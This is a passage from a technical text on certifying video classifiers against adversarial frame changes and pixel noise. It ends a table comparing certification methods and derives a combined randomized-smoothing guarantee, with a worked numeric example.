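| Gaussian smoothing | Any change shorter than R | Fails with probability at most α | Any size |
| Random subsets of frames | Any change to m frames | Same, or certain if all subsets are run | Any size |
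| Windows of consecutive frames | Any change to one block of frames | Certain | Any size |
| PatchCleanser's masks | Any content in one patch | Certain | Any size; tested on images |
| VideoStar | Small changes to pixel values | Certain | Small; minutes per video |
| STBP-IBP and STBP-Lipschitz | Small changes shared by all frames | Certain | About ten layers, 32 × 32 frames |

Methods that bound the outputs of every layer give proofs with no chance of error for the original network, but so far they have required small networks and inputs. Methods that delete or mask parts of the video can avoid both this size limit and the small chance of error in Gaussian smoothing, because the number of partial views is finite and a program can sometimes check them all. However, the network must still recognise the video from only part of it.

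An attacker may also combine the two kinds of change by replacing a few frames and adding faint noise to the rest. A classifier can guard against both by drawing a random subset of frames and adding Gaussian noise to it before each vote. If the faint changes have a total length L, they can lower the leading class's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ), and the replaced frames can then take away at most a further Δ. The prediction is therefore safe while

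Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ) > 1/2 + Δ.

For a 16-frame clip with k = 2, σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the guarantee holds when an attacker replaces any one frame and changes the others by a total length of up to 0.24. If the attacker replaces no frame, the limit rises to 0.32.
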